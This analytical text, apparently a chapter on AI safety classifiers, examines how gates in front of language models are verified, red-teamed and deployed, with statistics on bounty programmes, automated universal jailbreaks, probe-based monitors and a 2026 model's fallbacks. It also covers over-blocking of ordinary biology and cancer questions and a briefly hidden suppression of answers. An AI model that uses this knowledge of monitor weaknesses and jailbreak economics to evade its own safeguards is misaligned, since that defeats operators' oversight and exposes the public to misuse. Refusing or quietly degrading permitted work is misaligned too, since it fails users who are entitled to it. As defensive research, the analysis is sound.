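A gate can keep its average error within a limit and still pass the same prohibited request every time. Formal verification aims to prove that a classifier is correct for every input in a specified region. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply it to three toxicity classifiers they trained, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

They verify only the last layer of each classifier. By that point the model has turned the text into a list of numbers, x. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew boxes around the resulting points, after rotating the axes to fit the points more tightly. A box gives each number a lower limit l and an upper limit u, so the lowest possible total within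 it is

sum of min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ are the weights and b is the constant. If even this total gives a score above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, b is zero, and the box allows values from 1 to 2 for the first number and from 0 to 3 for the second. The lowest total is 2 − 3 = −1, which gives a score of 0.27. At a threshold of 0.5 the box fails, even if no text produces the values at that corner.

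Every box failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds tested. This adds little to ordinary testing, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, and a box that contains a point below the threshold cannot pass. Kezins and colleagues cite these texts as evidence that the failures are real, but running the classifier on the same 10,000 texts would have revealed them without any boxes.

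The researchers also fitted normal distributions to the toxic texts' points and calculated the share of each fitted distribution above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two error rates, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. On 100 separate toxic texts, the classifiers caught 85% for GPT-2, 100% for Llama and 86% for BERT. With so few test texts, chance could explain some of the differences, but the large gap for BERT suggests that its certificate depends heavily on how well the normal distribution fits. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would avoid assuming a normal distribution.

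The regions correspond only loosely to real text. Many points in a box may not match any possible prompt, and Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a failing point back into words. New toxic texts can also fall outside the box. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of held-out toxic texts, so even if it had passed, the proof would not have covered the rest.

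## Red-team tests: how much effort evasion takes

Calibrating a gate on collected examples limits false passes only for requests that resemble those examples, and an adversary will look for requests that don't. Operators therefore pay people to attack their gates, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teamers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious than methods that draw out a single toxic reply. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a universal jailbreak as a method that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a harmful project needs.

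The existence of a universal jailbreak cannot be inferred from a gate's false-pass rate. A gate that passes a random 1% of the ways to word any prohibited question has no universal jailbreak, yet someone with ten questions could expect to get them all through in about 1,000 attempts. Another gate might block every prohibited request except those with one rare feature that its test set lacks. Its measured false-pass rate would be zero, but anyone who learned about the feature could get ten answers in ten attempts.

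### Anthropic's first bounty programme

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*) invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. Language models had written the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. The researchers explained the system's design to the participants and gave them ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the questions the report answered. About 183 people actively participated, and the programme paid out $95,000.

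To grade the replies, the researchers first had a model without safeguards answer each question. A language model turned those answers into a rubric of expected technical details, and a grader counted how many of those details each submitted reply contained. A reply passed if it scored at least half the average for unguarded answers. If that average was 8 points out of 12, a reply needed 4. For most of the programme, participants could revise a report once after learning which replies had passed. Real attackers would rarely get such feedback, because most lack the expertise to judge an answer.

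None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different set of ten could have produced a very different result. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

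The grading was a weak point because the most successful reports mostly exploited the rubric. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring replies were much less useful than an unguarded model's. But participants could earn the money with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a jailbreak that gave more. The researchers traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which a better classifier would not have prevented.

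The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-block rate must have been close to 44%, which is too high for a public chatbot. The test is therefore evidence of how well a gate can resist attacks when its operator accepts almost any number of false blocks.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the model. Only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed harmful answer from the unguarded model, probably because participants had often changed what the question meant. The share fell to 14% with safety training, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added. Counting every prompt that passes a gate would therefore overstate how much harmful information gets out.

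To connect these results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues treat a project as a series of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which would be false if the attacker had a universal jailbreak. An expert who needs help with only one step would still have a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer.

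### What the 0.38% figure measures

The same paper describes an improved version that raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points over the same model without classifiers, which already refused some requests because of its training. This increase is often mistaken for the refusal rate itself, and Cunningham and colleagues later cite it that way.

This version also had a narrower policy, limited to chemical weapons, and human red-teamers never attacked it. The evidence for its strength comes from an automated test, in which it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in the training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. Because the policy was narrower, the drop in the false-block rate from 44% to 0.38% reflects both a better method and an easier task. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original CBRN policy, the rate was about 1.74%, still a 25-fold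 reduction. The new classifiers also stopped more of the old red-team prompts, but participants had designed those prompts to beat the prototype and might have found others that beat its successor.

### Reading the prompt and reply together

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack the two-classifier design again, this time with thresholds lenient enough for practical use. They found weaknesses that arose because neither classifier saw the whole exchange. Evading the classifiers often made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions where guessing would score 25%, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks.

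The replacement is a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the reply in the context of the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues used their existing prompt classifier, which worked well on whole exchanges without special training. The change increased the compute used by the safeguards by 50%, because a larger classifier now had to read every reply.

The classifier's threshold was set so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, this system refused 0.038%, while the older two-classifier system, with the same WildChat target, refused 0.073%. The shared target made the designs easier to compare, but it did not determine how often they would refuse real users.

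### A cascade of two classifiers

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one reads everything and escalates about 10% of traffic, and only the larger one can refuse. If running the larger classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the smaller one costs about 1/3, and the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this total. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, partly because the new larger classifier also used less compute than the original.

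A cascade also changes the error rates. Let p₁ and b₁ be the first classifier's false-pass and false-block rates, counting an escalation as a block, and let p₂ and b₂ be the second classifier's rates on the exchanges that reach it. Then

false-pass rate = p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

false-block rate = b₁b₂

If the first classifier misses 1% of prohibited exchanges and the second misses 5% of the rest, the cascade misses 5.95% overall. If the first escalates 10% of permitted exchanges and the second refuses 1% of those, the cascade blocks 0.1% of permitted exchanges. The second classifier cannot catch what the first misses, whereas a false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing time. The first threshold should therefore be low, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to catch the vast majority of their internal red-team examples.

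### Probes on the model's activations

The final system replaces the small first classifier with a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds them up:

z = w · activations + b

A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

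Training a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless paragraph and only later diverge. If half of such exchanges end badly, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the harmless paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to avoid this:

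1. They average z over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a block.
2. They weight each position's training loss in proportion to e^z, so that the highest-scoring positions matter most.

Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −3 and 2. The weights are then 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%, so the harmless opening hardly affects training. If the exchange is harmless, the same weighting puts almost all of the penalty on the false alarm, the score of 2. This is useful because a single high score can stop a reply.

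The best probe used every layer of the model and missed about 1.4% of attacks in a collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made different errors, and a combination of them missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the combination's weights on the test data, which inflates the result, though equal weights did almost as well.

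In the production system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score for an escalated exchange is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

This system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Ball and colleagues' theorems about weak filters do not apply to it directly, because the probe reads the model's internal state.

### What a discovery rate measures

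Red-teamers received eight target questions for each design, with a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack drew out answers to at least six of the eight questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A full universal jailbreak had to draw out answers to all eight.

| System | High-risk finds | Red-team queries | Queries per find | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
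|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The discovery rate is the number of finds divided by the number of queries. It measures how productive one group of attackers was under one set of rules. It is far lower than a false-pass rate, since even the best probe missed about one attack in 70. Most of those misses gave an attacker the answer to one question, whereas a find in the table had to work on six.

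The test's rules and the way participants work also affect the discovery rate. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, provided practice questions with their rubrics, and paid more for universal jailbreaks. They counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. A group that tests each idea with 100 small variations would have a lower discovery rate than one that tests each idea once, even if both took the same number of days to succeed.

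The comparison is also uncertain because there were few finds. If the final system were no harder to break than the two separate classifiers, the 14 finds would still have split at least this favourably about 15% of the time. Anthropic states that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half, but a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about 25% of the time. The evidence is better for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 finds in 993,000 queries. A split that favourable would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. These calculations treat finds as independent, so they would be less reliable if one skilled participant made several.

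### Improving both error rates

Compared with the two separate classifiers, the final system refused about a third less production traffic, and red-teamers made roughly a quarter as many finds per query. Changing the old system's thresholds would have improved one of these results but worsened the other. A classifier that better separates permitted from prohibited exchanges can reduce both false blocks and missed attacks. In automated tests, Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more attacks at a fixed false-block rate.

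Among the newer designs, the final system refused 0.050% of traffic and the two-stage cascade 0.036%, a difference of 140 requests per million. Some of the final system's apparent robustness could come from this stricter setting. The reduction in refusals is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the 0.38% came from a different policy and set of classifiers. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073%.

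### The chance of success over many attempts

Two finds in 226,000 queries is one per 113,000. If every query had that chance of producing a find, independently of the others, the chance of at least one find in n queries would be

1 − (1 − 1/113,000)ⁿ

| Queries | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 78,000 | 50% |
| 113,000 | 63% |
| 339,000 | 95% |

Real queries are not independent, because testers learn from the gate's decisions and their chance of success can rise with practice. Skill also varies. Suppose that 99 of every 100 testers never succeed, and one expert succeeds once every 1,130 queries on average. If they all send the same number of queries, the programme's rate is still one success per 113,000. But after 10,000 queries the expert has almost certainly succeeded and the others still have no chance, so the 8.5% in the table doesn't apply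 to any of them.

Reuse is the more serious problem. Finding a way past the classifier may take 113,000 queries, but after that the attacker, and anyone they tell, can ask each prohibited question in a single query.

Some developers now report robustness over repeated attempts. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model passes a test with a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI tested the model without its production classifiers, but the same measure would suit a gate. The measure matters because a model that refuses most single attempts can still be likely to fail over several. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of single attempts and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If ten attempts were independent, Astra would refuse all ten 41% of the time and Sol 0.5% of the time. The true figures could be higher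 against a clumsy attacker, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse a close variant too, and lower against an attacker who adapts.

### Finding no universal jailbreak

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that got it to answer all eight questions. With no successes in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, which for 198,000 queries is one universal jailbreak per 66,000 queries.

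This limit is too high to distinguish the final system from its predecessors. Participants found four full universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the two separate classifiers. At that rate, they would find none in 198,000 queries about 32% of the time. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find.

The two-stage cascade is a clearer warning against generalising from a bounty programme. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, and a system as weak as the two separate classifiers would have had only about a 4% chance of doing so well. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The 4% estimate applied only to the programme's participants and their methods, and the outside experts used different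 ones.

### Tests by outside experts

The UK AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of several leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system tested. The effort required varied greatly. For biological misuse, an expert broke one system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It also found that many systems had much weaker protection in subjects other than biology, and that more capable models were hardly more robust than less capable ones.

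Automation has since reduced the cost of each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated universal jailbreak of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query. With some further prompting, the replies contained on average 68% of the technical details in the grading rubric. That figure of $330 excludes months of research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the work even with the institute's help. Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop less skilled attackers with smaller budgets, but for well-funded experts a discovery rate of one per 100,000 queries is no longer much of an obstacle by itself.

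Operators also cannot rely on evasion to make the answers worse. In tests on three Claude models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that the strongest jailbreak evaded the deployed biology classifier on 92–100% of 25 harmful prompts and reduced the models' performance by less than 5%. The earlier attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured had lowered Claude Opus 4's score by between a third and more than half.

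OpenAI's gates have had similar results in cybersecurity. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the company's newest chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the company's own search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none.

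That zero applies to one jailbreak. The institute tested the same safeguards in several rounds and found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about before launch, but the institute expects further testing to uncover similar ones. Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute's testers could read the exact policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and they saw the classifiers' labels in real time. They therefore probably needed less time than an equally skilled outsider would. This extra access makes the test more useful to an operator looking for weaknesses to fix.

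### Making attempts expensive

The institute developed its automated attack on accounts that were exempt from bans. On ordinary accounts, the number of queries would matter more. If an operator allowed 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 660 days to send 660,000. If the operator closed accounts after 100 flagged requests, and half the attacker's queries were flagged, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. The institute recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a gate that classifies each exchange separately cannot detect that someone is searching for its weak spots.

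OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds. It may monitor these accounts more closely, block more of their requests, restrict some subjects or close the accounts. Businesses that offer OpenAI's models to their own customers can attach an identifier to each user, so that one attacker does not get the whole business blocked. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it considers high-risk.

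When prohibited requests are rare, most flags are mistakes, so counting flags over time is fairer than acting on a single one. At a false-block rate of 0.1%, a typical user would have to send about 100,000 permitted requests to collect 100 flags. But false-block rates vary between users. A virologist with a rate of 10% would collect 100 flags after about 1,000 permitted requests, and could have a flag record much like an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is a coarse tool for dual-use subjects, and offers verified researchers a separate access programme.

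Bans and rate limits mainly make a jailbreak harder to find. Once someone has found one, they can use it from a new account with very few queries, so the operator also has to detect and close it quickly. If a search takes 113,000 queries and the jailbreak then answers 1,000 questions, the attacker has used 113 search queries per answer. If the operator closes it after ten questions, that figure rises to 11,300. This would discourage people who need a steady supply of answers, such as criminals who run many cyberattacks, but would do little to stop someone whose project needs only those ten.

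## Deployed systems: what gets blocked and what gets through

Red-team tests measure how hard a gate is to evade, and public use gives evidence of whom it blocks by mistake. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Over the next five months, Anthropic retrained the model's gate, narrowed the gate's policy and changed what happened to some flagged requests.

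### The gate at launch

Anthropic released one model in two forms. It gave Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train a competing model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the user saw a notice.

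The cybersecurity gate is a cascade like the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, with a probe on the model's activations followed by a separate language model.

A false block affected app users and developers differently. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, people using the company's apps automatically got an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. Developers using the programming interface got a refusal with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

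Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so coverage can't be calculated by subtracting this figure from one. If every session had 20 requests and each request were flagged independently with the same probability, a session rate of 5% would mean that the gate flagged about 0.26% of requests. Flags probably cluster in sessions about a single subject, so the share of requests flagged would be higher for the same session rate.

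### The safety margin as a threshold

Anthropic made its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it deliberately blocks, much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system | Block |
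| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Most of the margin lies in the third group. Chow's rule favours a low threshold when a false pass is very harmful and suppression does little harm, and falling back to a good model inconveniences the user less than a refusal. Anthropic describes both harms but quantifies neither, so nobody outside the company can check whether the margin was the right width.

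A wide margin also limits what a weak jailbreak can achieve. Suppose a jailbreak lowers any request's score by 0.30. The toxin question that scored 0.83 would drop to 0.53. A threshold of 0.60 would let it through, but a threshold of 0.40 would still block it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that many jailbreaks are this weak and lower scores only into the margin. The margin doesn't stop a jailbreak that lowers scores past it, and a universal jailbreak does this for a whole class of harmful requests.

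Under one part of its policy, Fable 5's gate is meant to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could not find. The right label for a request can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model. The text of a request also rarely shows how hard the vulnerability will be to find, so the gate has to classify some requests before anyone could know the right label.

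### Coverage depends on who is asking

Several organisations that test AI models encountered the gate in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The table also includes a small test by seconds0, who asked the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Traffic or test | Share suppressed |
|---|---|
| All use, early data from Anthropic | under 5% of sessions |
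| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful tasks | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% of tasks |
| seconds0, all subjects | 36% of questions |
| seconds0, virology | 73% of questions |
| seconds0, high-school biology | 100% of questions |
| seconds0, mathematics and philosophy | 0% of questions |

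All of these figures are compatible with an average under 5%. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and the gate flagged all of them and nothing else, the average would be 4%, but a biology student would have no coverage while an accountant would have full coverage.

The results from seconds0 suggest that the low threshold was not the only cause. A classifier that ranked requests by danger should flag virology at least as often as high-school biology at any threshold. With so few questions in each subject, some of the difference may be chance. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so users of Anthropic's apps would still have received a reply to each.

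The measured effect of suppression also depended on how evaluators scored refusals. Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The model got 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8's correct answers account for the gap, so the gate must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. On the company's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, the same change in scoring lowered the result only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

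The results for Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined rate of 22.0%. Opus 4.8 on its own passed 15.8%. Fable 5's combined rate is consistent with its two separate rates only if Opus 4.8 took over in about 15% of tasks, not 35%. The evaluators may have weighted the tasks or counted refusals in a way the article does not explain.

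Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that users' basic questions about cancer also triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic replied that it had thought it necessary to be "overly conservative" and block most queries tied to biology work.

Anthropic's own test of refusals would not have revealed this problem. The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of benign prompts through the API and 0.49% in the Claude app. Those prompts came from 16 areas of the company's usage policy, such as surveillance and violent extremism. The results show that benign prompts on those subjects were rarely refused, but they provide no evidence about questions from a biology class.

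Evaluators also complained that they could not tell which model they were measuring. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches between models in a separate log, not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to do its verified evaluation because Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and the foundation did not want to expose its private questions. The article argues that a score without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the gate. Publishing two scores, as Vals AI did, at least shows how much the gate affects results for each kind of work.

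### What got through in tests

The system card contains one direct measurement of missed detections. Anthropic ran its model on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, a miss rate of 0.7%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.9% if the attempts were independent.

The gate flagged attempts after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. Scoring whole attempts therefore counts a late detection as a full success, even though the model may already have done some of the work. The test did not include any effort to evade the gate, and neither did the tests behind the launch chart, which SC Media summarised as showing that the safeguards blocked 100% of offensive tasks.

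For a harder test, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without safety training. The attacker had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short offensive task, and could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each protected by its own safeguards.

The comparison also shows that fallback offers limited protection on simple tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, and a flagged Fable 5 request goes to one of those models. An attacker who only wanted to finish these tasks could have used Opus 4.8 from the start and succeeded more than half the time. The gate restricts access to the ability that Fable 5 has beyond Opus 4.8, which matters mainly for harder tasks.

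The launch announcement cites a bounty programme that found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, participants in that public programme attacked Opus 4.8 behind a gate that was similar but not identical, because each probe has to fit its own model. They made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded twice, each time on a single, fairly simple task. In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak. If those submissions were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 0.15%.

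Bounty participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may be able to do both, so the bounty results probably overstate the effort an expert would need.

The UK AI Security Institute made faster progress, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably complete a long one. The institute cautioned that its methods were new to this setting and that these times should not be used to compare Fable 5 with other systems. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did not do so for single questions, and it was still unclear whether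 they would for long tasks when Fable 5 launched.

### Hidden suppression and its reversal

Anthropic also had a classifier for requests about developing frontier language models, such as the design of training pipelines or specialised chips. The company worried about speeding up competitors who might lack adequate safeguards. At launch, this gate weakened answers, and users got no notice of it.

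The policy lasted two days. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. Anthropic said it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, it said, which allowed the company to release quickly with very few false positives.

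Each visible block shows an attacker how the gate classified one more request, and hundreds of these decisions can help map its boundary. Hiding the blocks also keeps that information from honest users. A researcher whose code fails may spend days looking for the error without suspecting that the operator weakened the answer, and an evaluator may publish a score that reflects the suppression. Outsiders also could not check the claim that false positives are very rare.

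Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the visible filters frustrating but accepts that Anthropic was entitled to use them, and objects mainly to the hidden ones. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

### The June bypass and the July classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

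Anthropic says the bypass did little harm. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the Amazon researchers had reached only into the safety margin. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the comparison is sensible, and anyone with the report could repeat it on the public models.

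If the account is right, a false pass with almost no direct consequences led to nearly three weeks of zero coverage. An operator judging how bad a false pass is may therefore need to consider how governments react as well as how an attacker uses the answer.

Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade such findings, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for four properties:

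- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

If the first score is zero, grading stops and the finding counts as informational. Under that rule, Anthropic's own comparison would probably put the Amazon finding at the bottom of the scale. A false-pass rate counts such a finding the same as a jailbreak that helps an expert attack a power grid, so a severity scale adds information. However, a finding's score depends on when it is graded. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner now detects that flaw.

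For the July release, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not give a figure for that increase.

The 99% figure applies to one technique after the company had studied it. OpenAI's fixes for GPT-5.6 also stopped one known jailbreak completely, but the UK AI Security Institute kept finding others. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's gate before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

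### Fewer biology blocks, and the case for an early release

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. The company acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers therefore could not yet use Fable 5 for their work.

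If the traffic was comparable, the new gate lets through roughly 85 of every 100 biology requests that used to trigger a fallback, which suggests how broad the first gate was. The announcement includes no false-pass rate, only a statement that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content. The rate can't be inferred from the reduction either. Suppose the old gate produced 10,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for prohibited requests, and the new one produces 1,500. The reduction is 85% whether the new gate still catches all 20 or only 10.

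Anthropic defends launching with the broad gate because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until it had a better classifier. The timing supports this, since the improved version arrived about eight weeks after the launch. The blogger thezvi makes the same case from the user's side in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that the alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of sessions was using Opus all the time, not falling back in 1%.

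The argument is strong for programmers and analysts, who rarely encountered the gate and, despite the suspension in June, had about 40 days with a better model before the update. A biology student gained little from the early release but also lost little, because Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model until then. The argument is less complete for professional biologists, who were still falling back after August because of a policy on dual-use work that a more precise classifier would not remove.

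### A narrower policy in September

Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity policy with its next models. According to the Opus 5 system card, that model's gate matched Fable 5's except that it let anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocked the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to examine because they usually lack the source. Anthropic applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

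Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports on both missed harmful requests and false blocks. The classifiers scored at the top of the scale for recall on a collection of harmful cyber requests. To measure false blocks, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related traffic from two earlier models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5. It blocked more than Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

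This test uses real traffic, but a language model labels the sessions, and any session it wrongly labels suspicious is left out of the count of false blocks. Part of the improvement over Fable 5 on vulnerability searches also comes from the change in policy, because a gate makes fewer mistakes on requests it no longer has to block.

Outside testers also tried to evade the gate:

| Tester | Effort against Fable 5.1 | Result |
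|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, automated attacker | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to 2 dual-use questions |

Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded on none of 100 harmful questions, so the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 3%. This is the closest thing in the system card to a false-pass rate under attack, and it applies only to that attacker.

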